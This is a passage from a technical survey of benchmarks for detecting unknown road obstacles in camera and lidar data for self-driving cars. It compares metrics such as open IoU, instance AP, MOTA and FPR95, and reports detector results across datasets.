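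Grcić and colleagues object that a network trained only on known classes may give an unknown object the same features as a known one. No score computed from those features could then separate the two. This is less of a worry with DINOv2 or DINOv3, which learned their features from far more than 19 classes.

UEM computes its likelihood ratio in a small module beside the frozen segmentation network, so outlier training leaves the known-class labels unchanged. The anomaly score also subtracts the frozen network's largest class output. The module adds 788,000 parameters to the segmentation network's 101 million, an increase of 0.8%. This figure does not measure running time, and the car must still run the large DINOv2 backbone.

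Freezing the network does not seem to make detection worse. Nayal and colleagues also trained their DINOv2 network with the scoring rules of PEBAL and RbA. On RoadAnomaly, UEM's AP was 92.9%, about the same as PEBAL's 93.0% and above RbA's 89.4%. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, UEM's AP was 79.0%, while the other two were near 50%.

**Joint training.** A third approach trains one network for both tasks and relies on the balance between their losses to preserve accuracy on the known classes. DenseHybrid adds a small branch that estimates the probability that a pixel is an outlier, and combines this estimate with the energy of the ordinary class outputs. This adds 2.8 ms to the 60.9 ms above. On the simulated streets of StreetHazards, DenseHybrid's mIoU was 63.0%, compared with 65.0% for the network used with plain softmax.

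*Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared encoder with two decoders, one for the known classes and one for anomalies. This network reached an mIoU of 70.8% on Cityscapes and 62.8% on BDD-Anomaly, compared with 71.1% and 64.1% for the same kind of network without anomaly detection. The second decoder also adds computation for every image.

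*Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (2021) likewise reports no significant loss of accuracy from sharing features, even though its outlier images sometimes contained known classes. But the small, fast networks that cars need may lack the capacity for both tasks. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) used a fast network called SwiftNet. Adding an energy term to its training loss lowered accuracy on the known classes, whether or not the test images contained anomalies. The paper attributes this to the network's limited capacity.

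### What mIoU on Cityscapes leaves out

All these accuracy losses come from comparing class labels before the anomaly threshold is applied. In use, the detector overrides the label of every pixel it flags. If it flags half of a pedestrian, the car loses the "person" label there, but mIoU still counts those pixels as correct. Labeling an unknown object as road doesn't count as an error either, because the object's pixels are void.

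By this measure, a frozen network therefore appears to lose no accuracy, no matter how many known-class pixels its detector flags as anomalies. Measuring the full loss requires test images with labels for both the known classes and the anomalies, which most anomaly benchmarks lack. Shoeb and colleagues note that researchers usually test anomaly detection on one dataset and segmentation of known classes on another.

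### Open IoU

Grcić and colleagues proposed open IoU to count these errors. It works as follows:

1. Set the threshold at which the detector catches 95% of anomalous pixels.
2. Replace the class label of every flagged pixel with "anomaly".
3. For each known class c, compute TP / (TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of pixels of class c that still have the label c. FP includes anomalous pixels that the detector missed and the network labelled c. FN includes pixels of class c that the detector flagged. The final score, open mIoU, averages over the known classes only, so it equals ordinary mIoU when the detector is perfect.

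Suppose a test set has 9,000 road pixels, 1,000 car pixels and 100 pixels from a crate. The network labels 100 road pixels as car and 100 car pixels as road. The anomaly detector flags 95 of the crate pixels, and the other five keep the label "road". It also flags 750 road or car pixels that the network had labelled correctly.

| | Road | Car | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IoU | 8,900 / 9,100 = 97.8% | 900 / 1,100 = 81.8% | 89.8% |
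| Open IoU, 450 road and 300 car pixels flagged | 8,450 / 9,105 = 92.8% | 600 / 1,100 = 54.5% | 73.7% |
| Open IoU, 750 road pixels flagged | 8,150 / 9,105 = 89.5% | 900 / 1,100 = 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Open IoU, nothing flagged | 8,900 / 9,200 = 96.7% | 900 / 1,100 = 81.8% | 89.3% |

The two middle rows have the same false positive rate, 7.5%, but their open mIoU differs by 12 points. False alarms lower open mIoU more when they fall on classes with few pixels, because the metric weights every class equally.

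The last row shows why the threshold has to be set by recall. A detector that flags nothing misses the whole crate but still scores 89.3%, because the crate is small compared with the road. Open IoU measures how much ordinary segmentation accuracy remains at a given recall, and does not by itself measure anomaly detection.

Open mIoU can exceed ordinary mIoU. If the detector flags a road pixel that the network had wrongly labelled as car, the pixel still counts as a miss for road but no longer counts as a false positive for car, so open mIoU rises slightly.

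### Results on StreetHazards and ISSU

In 2022 only StreetHazards had suitable labels. Grcić and colleagues set the threshold on one of its two test towns, measured open IoU on the other, then swapped the towns and averaged. The table gives some of their results in per cent:

| Method | Outlier training | mIoU | Open mIoU | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | no | 65.0 | 35.1 | 27.9 |
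| Maximum logit | no | 65.0 | 41.2 | 22.5 |
| Separate outlier output | yes | 66.6 | 33.9 | 56.2 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 61.7 | 43.8 | 17.7 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 63.0 | 45.8 | 13.0 |

Plain softmax loses nothing in ordinary mIoU but almost 30 points in open mIoU. DenseHybrid's ordinary mIoU is two points lower than plain softmax's, but its open mIoU is more than ten points higher. The network with the best ordinary mIoU has the worst open mIoU because its detector flags over half of the normal pixels as anomalies at 95% recall.

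*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* brought the measure to real images in 2025 with ISSU, the dataset of Indian streets. It also reports open mIoU at a second threshold, where the detector flags 5% of known pixels. Delić and colleagues added SAFe in September 2026. Each cell gives ordinary mIoU, then open mIoU at 95% recall, then open mIoU at 5% false positives:

| Detector | Trained on Indian streets, single images | Trained on Indian streets, video frames | Trained on Cityscapes, single images |
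|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | 73.8 / 68.4 / 67.6 | 59.5 / 6.7 / 55.7 | 66.8 / 7.9 / 63.4 |
| UNO | 73.7 / 68.4 / 65.9 | 59.0 / 9.8 / 55.2 | 68.1 / 12.0 / 65.6 |
| RbA | 72.9 / 67.8 / 66.5 | 57.8 / 41.7 / 55.6 | 57.5 / 11.9 / 55.1 |
| PEBAL | 72.9 / 67.8 / 67.1 | 57.8 / 46.2 / 55.7 | 57.5 / 34.2 / 55.4 |
| PixOOD | 65.8 / 47.8 / 60.9 | 55.1 / 32.9 / 52.2 | 56.3 / 20.4 / 52.8 |
| SAFe | 64.5 / 23.7 / 45.6 | 56.7 / 17.3 / 37.8 | 52.7 / 24.5 / 41.9 |

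On single images from familiar streets, the best detectors lose only about five points of mIoU at 95% recall. On the video frames, which come from a cheaper camera, UNO's mIoU falls from 59.0% to 9.8% at the same recall, because it wrongly flags 90% of the known pixels as anomalous. At 5% false positives, it catches 85% of the anomalous pixels and keeps an open mIoU of 55.2%, so nearly all of the loss comes from raising recall from 85% to 95%.

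However, the 5% threshold can make a weak detector look better than it is. Trained on Cityscapes, PixOOD loses only 3.5 points at this setting but detects just a third of the anomalous pixels.

SAFe's results show how much the location of false alarms matters. After training on Indian streets, SAFe loses 19 points on single images at 5% false positives, while PixOOD loses five. Because SAFe suppresses anomaly scores on road, sky and three other background classes, its false alarms probably fall mostly on the other 14 classes, many of which cover few pixels. On familiar streets, SAFe's open mIoU at 95% recall is 45 points below that of UNO and EAM, which makes it hard to accept there Delić and colleagues' claim that its way of assigning classes is a viable alternative to ordinary segmentation. On single images after training on Cityscapes, however, SAFe does better than both.

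ISSU also compares detectors with and without outlier training. On single images from familiar streets, outlier training lowered RbA's ordinary mIoU from 73.1% to 72.9%, far less than the 2.5-point drop that Shoeb and colleagues measured. It raised RbA's open mIoU at 95% recall from 36.4% to 67.8%. PEBAL also lost 0.2 points of ordinary mIoU and gained 3.6 of open mIoU, while EAM improved slightly on both. On the video frames, RbA and PEBAL lost no ordinary mIoU and gained over 35 points of open mIoU. For a car that has to catch nearly all anomalous pixels, skipping outlier training to protect ordinary mIoU would usually have meant fewer correct labels on the known classes.

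## Instance, video and lidar benchmarks

Open IoU, like earlier scores, treats each camera image as a separate map of pixels. A self-driving car must also count the objects ahead, track them over time and estimate their distance. Since 2022, researchers have built benchmarks for these abilities from masks of individual objects, video sequences and lidar scans.

### Neighbouring anomalies as separate objects

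SegmentMeIfYouCan treats touching sheep as one component. If four touching sheep cover 2,000 pixels each, a detector that marks all 8,000 pixels as a single region gets perfect pixel and component scores without distinguishing the animals.

For OoDIS, Nekrasov and colleagues drew a mask and a bounding box for every anomalous object in the test images of RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found. They allowed no group labels, so each sheep and each box in a stack counts as a separate object. RoadAnomaly21 went from 262 components to 739 objects. RoadObstacle21 went from 388 components to 557 objects, but only the second count covers its 85 night and bad-weather images, so relabelling explains only part of that increase.

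A detector entered in OoDIS must output a separate mask and confidence value for each object. A mask is correct if its ordinary IoU with one object exceeds a threshold. Sorting the masks by confidence gives a precision-recall curve over objects instead of pixels, and the area under it is the instance AP. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 50%, while the main score averages AP over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. In the example, the region's IoU with each sheep is 2,000/8,000, or 25%, so the detector has four misses and one false alarm.

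Small objects are harder to match at the stricter thresholds, and OoDIS counts objects as small as 10 pixels. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side of a 10 × 10 pixel object, the IoU is 100/144, or 69%, and the object counts as found at only four of the ten thresholds. The same error on a 100 × 100 pixel object gives an IoU of 96%, which passes all ten.

Nekrasov and colleagues tested three detectors. Mask2Anomaly groups connected anomalous pixels into objects. UGainS takes points where RbA's anomaly score is high and asks Segment Anything to outline the object at each one. U3HS uses no outlier images and clusters the network's features in uncertain regions. The table shows instance AP in per cent, next to the pixel AP that Liu and colleagues list for Mask2Anomaly:

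| Test images | Mask2Anomaly, pixel AP | Mask2Anomaly, instance AP | UGainS, instance AP | U3HS, instance AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 69.5 | 11.7 | 27.1 | 0.2 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 95.5 | 4.8 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 92.8 | 17.2 | 27.2 | 0.2 |

Mask2Anomaly has its highest pixel AP but its lowest instance AP on RoadAnomaly21. The two figures may come from different training runs and are based on slightly different selections of images, but neither difference could plausibly explain a gap of 90 points. Crowded scenes are a more likely cause, since some RoadAnomaly21 images show several dozen sheep. Even at the most lenient threshold, Mask2Anomaly's instance AP (AP50) is only 9.0%. UGainS, which is based on RbA, also has an instance AP far below its pixel AP of about 95%.

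UGainS leads because of its results on small objects. On objects of more than 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly does better, with an instance AP of 32.2% compared with 17.4% for UGainS.

When the benchmark scores boxes instead of masks, the average AP falls from 25.2% to 11.1% for UGainS and from 13.7% to 1.2% for Mask2Anomaly. A few stray pixels can greatly enlarge a mask's box while hardly changing the mask's IoU. UGainS outputs an average of 12.4 boxes per image, while the images contain an average of 2.2 anomalous objects, so on average at least ten boxes per image must be wrong. The number of boxes is high partly because Nekrasov and colleagues set low confidence thresholds to obtain many predictions.

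They also point out that allowing UGainS 100 boxes per image instead of ten raises its recall only from 39.1% to 41.5%, and conclude that the methods can't handle flocks. But UGainS averages 12 boxes per image, so the higher limit adds few boxes, and the low AP on RoadAnomaly21 is better evidence for this conclusion. *Prior2Former* (2025), which adds evidential uncertainty to a mask network, and SAFe have since entered the benchmark.

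### Tracking obstacles through a video

Still-image benchmarks score each frame separately, so they can't show whether a detector follows an object steadily or keeps losing it. Earlier real datasets also had too few labelled frames per sequence to test this. For *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval*, Maag and colleagues filmed 20 sequences from a vehicle approaching objects on the street, starting 20 m away. These sequences make up the Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) dataset, which has 13 types of object, including umbrellas, scooters and a gnome. The team recorded 25 frames per second and labelled every eighth frame, marking everything beside the road as void.

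CARLA-WildLife shows 18 types of object, such as pigs, canoes and crocodiles, on roads in the CARLA simulator. Its 26 sequences run at ten frames per second, and the simulator supplies exact labels for every frame, including each object's identity and distance. The objects in both sets stand still. A third set shows moving dogs and bouncing balls but comes without labels.

Both labelled sets use pixel and component scores, along with measures from ordinary object tracking. The main one is multiple object tracking accuracy:

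MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / true objects

Each term is a total over all frames. An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives a new number to an object it was already following. MOTA is 1 for a perfect tracker and negative when there are more errors than objects.

As a baseline, Maag and colleagues ran maximized entropy with meta-classification on each frame. Their tracker then linked regions in successive frames that overlapped or had nearby centres, and extrapolated an object's path through frames where the detector missed it.

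| | SOS | CARLA-WildLife |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 85.6% | 79.5% |
| FPR95 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Component F1 | 35.8% | 45.5% |
| MOTA | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Objects tracked in at least 80% of frames | 9 of 26 | 24 of 62 |
| Objects tracked in under 20% of frames | 3 of 26 | 8 of 62 |

On SOS, the detector separates obstacle pixels from road pixels well, but the tracker makes more errors than there are objects, mainly because the meta-classifier, trained on the simulated videos, did not discard enough false alarms. When Maag and colleagues trained it on the other SOS sequences instead, MOTA rose from −0.08 to 0.31 and component F1 from 35.8% to 50.3%, but the number of objects tracked in at least 80% of frames only rose from nine to ten. This improvement requires labelled anomalies from the same kind of road, which a developer could not count on having.

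Persistence across frames can also help identify false alarms. Before grouping similar objects into clusters, the team discarded every region that the tracker had followed for fewer than ten frames. This removed 38% of the regions in SOS and 19% in CARLA-WildLife, and the clusters became purer. However, the paper does not report how many of the discarded regions were real obstacles. Waiting for ten frames also takes 0.4 seconds at the SOS frame rate, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 m, and one second in CARLA-WildLife, during which it travels 14 m.

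### The 2025 video benchmark and Segment Anything 2

SOS sequences have only about 56 labelled frames each. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) combined SOS, Lost and Found, and the lidar-guided Small Obstacle dataset with a new set of longer videos, Apolloscape Road-Obstacle. For the new set, they took 12 sequences with 12,480 frames from the Chinese driving dataset Apolloscape and treated traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins on the road as obstacles. They removed obstacles under 225 pixels from SOS and Lost and Found, and those under 100 pixels from the Small Obstacle dataset.

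The stronger baseline, CC-SAM2, is built on Segment Anything 2 (SAM 2), a general model that follows objects through a video. SAM 2 can outline an object but does not name its class, so CC-SAM2 keeps it frozen and adds a new decoder trained to output the known driving classes. CC-SAM2 processes two labelled frames at a time and uses the maximum logit as its anomaly score. An untrained alternative, which used CLIP to classify SAM 2's masks, had an AP below 3% on all three older sets.

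The table compares CC-SAM2 with the best result from any single-frame detector for each metric. The best AP, FPR95 and component F1 come from different detectors. All figures are percentages.

| Test videos | AP, single frame | AP, CC-SAM2 | FPR95, single frame | FPR95, CC-SAM2 | Component F1, single frame | Component F1, CC-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 43.0 | 57.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 46.7 | 14.7 |
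| SOS | 86.2 | 79.2 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| Small Obstacle | 5.1 | 14.0 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| Apolloscape | 0.7 | 2.1 | 64.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four sets. Rai and colleagues attribute this to its use of several frames, but the comparison doesn't isolate that factor. SAM 2 also differs from the single-frame networks in architecture and has far more training data. There is no test of CC-SAM2 with just one frame.

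The single-frame detectors were also weaker than they should have been. RbA has a component F1 of 7.5% here on Lost and Found, but Shoeb and colleagues list 59.3% for it on the NoKnown subset. On SOS, the single-frame detector of Maag and colleagues reached an AP of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 1.3% in 2022, better than CC-SAM2 on both measures. Chance AP is about 0.9% in both papers, so they seem to score the same region. The later test removed small obstacles, which should if anything have made it easier.

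Rai and colleagues did vary the number of frames that CC-SAM2 processes together, using SOS:

| Frames | Time spanned | AP | FPR95 | Average sIoU | Average component precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 s | 65.3% | 3.5% | 31.9% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 1.0 s | 42.6% | 2.7% | 22.4% | 59.6% |
| 8 | 2.2 s | 16.9% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 26.5% |

With four frames instead of two, a larger share of each flagged region was obstacle, but the detector covered less of the true obstacles. With eight frames, both measures fell sharply. The labelled frames are about a third of a second apart, so an obstacle can look quite different by the last frame. Rai and colleagues suspect that more frames would help if they were closer together. The AP of 65.3% with two frames is 14 points below the figure for the same set-up in the main results, and Rai and colleagues do not explain the difference.

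The benchmark measures flicker with its own score, video consistency, which takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip and calculates the share that the detector flags in every frame. A detector that flags the whole image would get 100%, so Rai and colleagues calculate the same measure for the background and take the harmonic mean of the two, which they call VC\*.

This correction is weak because the background is so large. If obstacle consistency is 40% and background consistency is 98%, VC\* is 57%. If false alarms spread and lower background consistency to 90%, VC\* only falls to 55%. On SOS, plain maximum logit uses no information from other frames but has a VC\* of 60.2%, compared with 43.3% for CC-SAM2. On the long Apolloscape videos, CC-SAM2 does best, but with a VC\* of only 8.3%.

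There is some evidence that using several frames helps remove false alarms, but hardly any that it recovers missed objects. The tracker of Maag and colleagues is designed to bridge gaps in detection, but they did not test it without this step. A tracker cannot recover an object that the detector misses in every frame.

### Spotting the Unexpected: anomalies in lidar scans

Lidar measures distances with its own laser light, so it works in the dark and can detect a grey box on grey asphalt by its shape, but it produces a sparse cloud of points instead of a full image. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) investigated whether methods from the image benchmarks also work on such data.

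The team drove a car with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar, which together cover all directions. In 68 of the 70 sequences with anomalies, they placed the objects themselves, including chairs, ladders, pillows, swimming noodles and a surfboard. Two people watched for traffic at either end of the road, and a third removed the object if a vehicle approached. The other two sequences show objects the team came across while driving. The public validation set has 19 sequences with 1,960 scans, and the hidden test set has 51 sequences with 8,022 scans.

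Annotators labelled each point as inlier, anomaly or unlabelled. An anomaly is an object that could endanger the car and does not occur in the training data. Objects that occur in the training data without a class of their own, such as bins and parking meters, are unlabelled, which has the same effect as void. To find these unlabelled objects, the team also checked what the baseline detectors had flagged. This makes the labels more consistent but may have removed some of those detectors' false alarms from the score.

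The labels extend to 150 m, but the benchmark scores only points within 50 m. The detectors train largely on SemanticKITTI, an older lidar dataset whose labels end at 50 m. The benchmark also ignores objects with fewer than five points. The 128 beams span 45 degrees vertically, so neighbouring beams are about 12 cm apart at 20 m and 31 cm at 50 m. A box 30 cm high may therefore return only a single row of points at 50 m.

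*ReinSeg* (2026) counts 87,499 anomalous points among the 193,879,969 scored points of the validation set, or about 45 of the 99,000 in an average scan. Chance AP is therefore about 0.05%.

Besides AP and FPR95 over points, the benchmark reports panoptic quality, which combines the accuracy of the outlines with the number of objects found:

PQ = (average IoU of the found objects) × TP / (TP + FP/2 + FN/2)

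An object counts as found if a prediction overlaps it with an IoU above 50%. The second factor equals F1. The table gives test results for five methods adapted from image segmentation, all using the lidar network Mask4Former-3D. The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1.

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found | False objects per true object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% | 2 |
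| Void classifier | 3.9% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 1.0% | 81.5% | 26.1% | 23 |
| RbA | 0.8% | 100% | 24.0% | 14 |
| Dropout, 50 runs | 0.1% | 82.4% | 2.3% | 1 |

RbA has an AP of 95.1% on the images of RoadObstacle21. Anomalies are rarer among the lidar points, but if RbA's error rates had been the same there, this rarity could have lowered its AP to no lower than about 74%. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the network often labels large anomalies as pedestrians or vehicles, with high confidence. In one example, it labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle".

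The ensemble did best here, although it was close to chance in the SegmentMeIfYouCan tests. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute its lower FPR95 to disagreement between its three networks. It is still a poor detector. Example scans in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which introduced LIDO, show the ensemble giving high anomaly scores to many ordinary road and building points.

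The STU team also ran four image detectors on the front camera and scored them on the lidar points within its view. On the validation set, the camera version of RbA had an AP of 37.1%, compared with 1.6% for the lidar version over the full 360° view, so the objects could be detected. The camera detectors' FPR95 was between 62% and 78%, far worse than on image benchmarks. The team attributes this to unfamiliar streets, differences between the Cityscapes and SemanticKITTI labels, and imperfect alignment between camera and lidar.

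### Training on raised patches of road

Lidar detectors have since improved greatly by training on artificial outliers. Pasting objects from another dataset works badly in lidar, because the density of points depends on the distance and the sensor, and a real object also blocks the view of whatever is behind it. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made outliers from the road itself. Their program picks a random patch of road, pulls its points towards the sensor to form a compact cluster and raises them. The network has one extra output for each known class, and the anomaly score is

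ΔE = ln (Σ exp(extra outputs) / Σ exp(known-class outputs))

The score is above zero when the extra outputs outweigh the known classes. According to the paper, the method lowered FPR95 by 36% compared with the strongest earlier method.

The same group changed both parts in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Smooth random noise now determines which points of the patch rise and by how much, giving the artificial objects more varied shapes. A small module also adjusts the anomaly score to correct for the network's bias towards common classes, such as road and building, over rare ones such as bicycle. This detector, NDP, reached an AP of 61.3% on the STU test set, more than ten times the previous best. The low scores of 2025 therefore came mostly from the detectors and their training, not from a limit of the sensor. However, raised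 patches of road resemble the benchmark's staged objects in that both stick up from the road surface, so the score is weaker evidence of how well NDP detects anomalies elsewhere.

### DriveOSS: lidar in rain, snow and darkness

STU contains only clear daytime scenes and does not label the known classes in scans with anomalies. DriveOSS (October 2026) was designed to fill both gaps. Yan and colleagues used the same lidar model as STU, along with six cameras, and recorded 12,661 frames in 52 sequences. Nineteen sequences contain only known objects, and 33 also contain anomalies, some placed by the team and some encountered in traffic. The routes with and without anomalies do not overlap, so a detector cannot benefit from recognising the place.

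DriveOSS labels anything outside the 19 known classes as an anomaly if it is on the drivable surface or directly beside it. Benches, bus shelters and bins farther from that surface are labelled void. Unlike STU, DriveOSS therefore counts some bins and advertising signs as anomalies, although the SemanticKITTI scans used for training contain similar objects without a class of their own. Yan and colleagues specify no maximum distance for scoring.

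The table gives AP, then FPR95, both in per cent, for two anomaly scores on three networks. Chance AP is roughly 0.3%, judging by detectors that flag nearly every point.

| Network | RbA, lidar | RbA, lidar and camera | Maximum logit, lidar | Maximum logit, lidar and camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask4Former-3D | 12.6 / 100 | 5.8 / 100 | 10.4 / 97.6 | 5.9 / 98.5 |
| LCPS | 0.4 / 96.2 | 1.8 / 89.3 | 0.4 / 83.1 | 1.5 / 77.0 |
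| P3Former | 3.5 / 45.9 | – | 0.4 / 99.8 | – |

RbA on Mask4Former-3D has the highest AP in the benchmark but an FPR95 of 100%, as it did on STU. Some anomalies probably lie inside masks that the network confidently assigns to a known class, so RbA can reach 95% recall only by flagging everything. The choice of network matters as much as the anomaly score, since RbA's FPR95 more than doubles when LCPS replaces P3Former. LIDO, which was designed for lidar anomalies, has an AP of only 4.4% but the lowest FPR95, 32.7%.

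Adding a camera lowered Mask4Former-3D's AP with all five anomaly scores that Yan and colleagues tried, although it raised mIoU on the known classes from 35.0% to 48.4% in scenes without anomalies. The camera slightly raised LCPS's AP. Both fused networks used only the front camera, while the benchmark evaluates points all around the car, so the experiment gives little evidence of what all six cameras could add.

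DriveOSS also labels the known classes, so it can measure open IoU. LIDO's ordinary mIoU is 41.0%, but its open mIoU is 23.0% at a threshold chosen to give 95% recall on the validation set. The IoU of the anomaly class is 1.1%, so almost all flagged points are false alarms.

DriveOSS includes night, rain and snow scenes, but its scores pool all points, so they mainly measure how well a detector finds anomalies in clear weather. Clear scenes supply 47% of the test frames but 77% of the anomalous points, while night scenes supply 4%, rain 6% and snow 8%.

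### Where the benchmarks agree, and how recent the results are

All three kinds of benchmark show that a detector can rank pixels or points well and still be poor at finding objects, and that false alarms are a large part of the problem. UGainS outputs more than five boxes for every true object on OoDIS, false regions push MOTA below zero on SOS, and maximum logit reports 23 false objects for every true one on STU. These results are not directly comparable because the benchmarks define false objects and choose thresholds differently.

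The ranking of methods on still images does not carry over to video and lidar. RbA ranks near the top of the obstacle track but below a simple ensemble on STU. CC-SAM2 beats retrained single-frame detectors on FPR95 but loses to several of them on component F1. Training on artificial outliers helps in both images and lidar, provided the outliers suit the sensor.

The lidar evidence is the newest. All the DriveOSS results come from the team that made it, and no other group has had time to repeat them. Two further papers appeared in November 2026. ReinSeg combines the STU lidar with all eight cameras, while *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026) trains partly on the raised road patches introduced with NDP. Both report results on STU's public validation sequences instead of its hidden test set. NDP's 61.3% comes from the hidden test set, but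 Yan and colleagues did not test NDP, so it is still unknown how well the best STU detector works at night, in rain or in snow.

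## False positives at high recall

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more obstacles but also wrongly flags more of the road. *HazardNet* (2023), a paper on detecting road debris, warns that a car braking hard for a false alarm on a motorway can cause a serious accident with the vehicles around it. The benchmarks measure false alarms with FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall. The best values are now below 0.1%, but the number of pixels wrongly flagged also depends on how many pixels the rate is calculated over.

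### From FPR95 to flagged pixels

In RoadObstacle21, obstacles cover 0.12% of the image area and the scored road covers 39%, according to Chan and colleagues. Williams's formula then gives the precision at 95% recall:

precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + FPR95 × 39.08 / 0.12)

The table applies this to an average image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, which would contain about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels.

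| Detector | FPR95 | Road pixels wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 16.6% | 135,000 | 2% |
| SynBoost | 3.1% | 25,000 | 9% |
| Maximized entropy | 0.8% | 6,500 | 27% |
| RbA | 0.08% | 650 | 78% |
| SAFe | 0.04% | 320 | 88% |

Maximized entropy had the best FPR95 on this track in 2021, yet nearly three quarters of the pixels it flags at this setting are road. RbA's 650 wrong pixels would give the same FPR95 whether they formed a single patch of about 25 × 25 pixels or a dozen scattered specks.

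The precision figures apply only to a test set with an obstacle in every image. If one frame in 1,000 contained an obstacle and the error rates stayed the same, RbA's precision would be about 0.4%. It would still wrongly flag about 650 pixels per frame, so the number of false positives per frame is a more useful measure for ordinary driving.

The anomalies on the anomaly track are much larger, so maximized entropy's precision at 95% recall is 52% there, even though it wrongly flags about an eighth of the average image.

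Precision falls sharply over the last few per cent of recall. Maximized entropy's best pixel-level F1 on the obstacle track is 79.6%, which requires a precision of at least 66%. Loosening the threshold from there until recall reaches 95% lowers precision to 27%.

### Why FPR95 can jump to 100%

FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, so a few missed objects can determine it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 obstacle pixels. A detector scores 960 of them above every road pixel and gives the other 40, along with the whole road, the lowest possible score. Its FPR95 is 0% and its AP is about 96%. If it misses 60 pixels instead of 40, recall stays at 94% until the threshold drops to the lowest score, where the detector flags every pixel. FPR95 is then 100%, although AP is still about 94%.

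Shoeb and colleagues list the segment-based likelihood-ratio detector, LR, as having an AP of 83.7% but an FPR95 of 100% on the NoKnown subset of Lost and Found. In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024) explain that the FPR95 is so high because Segment Anything missed more than 5% of the obstacles, failing to outline them as separate segments, and LR treats the missed ones as free road. Segment Anything missed them partly because small obstacles can lie between its evenly spaced prompts. Because FPR95 counts pixels and small obstacles cover few of them, the share of obstacles missed may be well above 5%.

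Road inpainting shows the same pattern. On the 30 validation images of the obstacle track, its AP is 90.4% but its FPR95 is 98.9%. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, its AP is similar on the test and validation images, but its FPR95 is 99.1% on the test images and only 3.1% on the validation images. The method never examines obstacles that the segmentation network leaves outside the road. In one example from Lis and colleagues, the network mistook an obstacle next to a vehicle's shadow for background.

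These two failures produce nearly the same FPR95, but LR's is more dangerous if the route planner uses the same road map as road inpainting. The car will then avoid the obstacles that road inpainting skips, but it may drive into those that LR skips.

RbA has a milder form of the problem. Its FPR95 is 0.08% on RoadObstacle21 but 22.6% on NoKnown, where DenseHybrid has almost the same AP and an FPR95 of only 2.1%. When Rai and colleagues retrained RbA for their video benchmark, its FPR95 on Lost and Found was 94.4%, about the same as for random scores, yet its AUROC was 87.3%. The two figures are compatible because the lowest-scoring 5% of obstacle pixels ranked below nearly all of the background, while the other 95% ranked above at least 91% of it on average.

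An FPR95 near 100% therefore means that no usable threshold reaches 95% recall. It doesn't measure false alarms at a stricter threshold, where LR raises few. Measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate, as ISSU does at 5%, avoids the sudden jump.

### Glare, cracks and falling snow

Chan and colleagues also scored each road surface in RoadObstacle21 separately. The table shows AP in per cent:

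| Surface | Images | Maximum softmax | Road inpainting | SynBoost | Maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 2.1 | 29.4 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Cracked road, snow beside it | 40 | 11.7 | 21.0 | 46.1 | 77.1 |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8 | 83.1 | 53.8 | 64.3 |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 98.6 |
| Bricks | 39 | 32.7 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| Dark asphalt with leaves | 47 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 89.3 | 96.9 |
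| Grey asphalt | 66 | 43.4 | 93.5 | 81.2 | 94.8 |

They warn that cracks and leaves may trigger false positives, and that a detector may mistake a gravel or wet surface for an anomaly. The results support this better for wet and cracked roads than for leaves and gravel. Eight of the eleven detectors they tested had their lowest AP on the sunlit wet road. Road inpainting did worst on the cracked road, probably because it cannot redraw a crack exactly. Gravel was the worst surface only for the void classifier, and plain softmax did best on the asphalt with leaves.

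AP also falls when a detector misses obstacles, for example because glare hides them, or when obstacle pixels are rarer. So the table shows where detectors perform poorly, but it doesn't prove that false alarms are the cause.

Lis and colleagues provide more direct evidence about road texture. When they trained their comparison network without the noise that imitates rough surfaces, FPR95 on their own daylight images rose from 2.3% to 14.8%, but on the smoother roads of the Fishyscapes validation images it stayed at 3.1%. Road markings and fine texture also cause false positives because the inpainting never reproduces them perfectly. When the team compared the original and inpainted images by colour alone, without the network, FPR95 on the daylight images was 40.2%.

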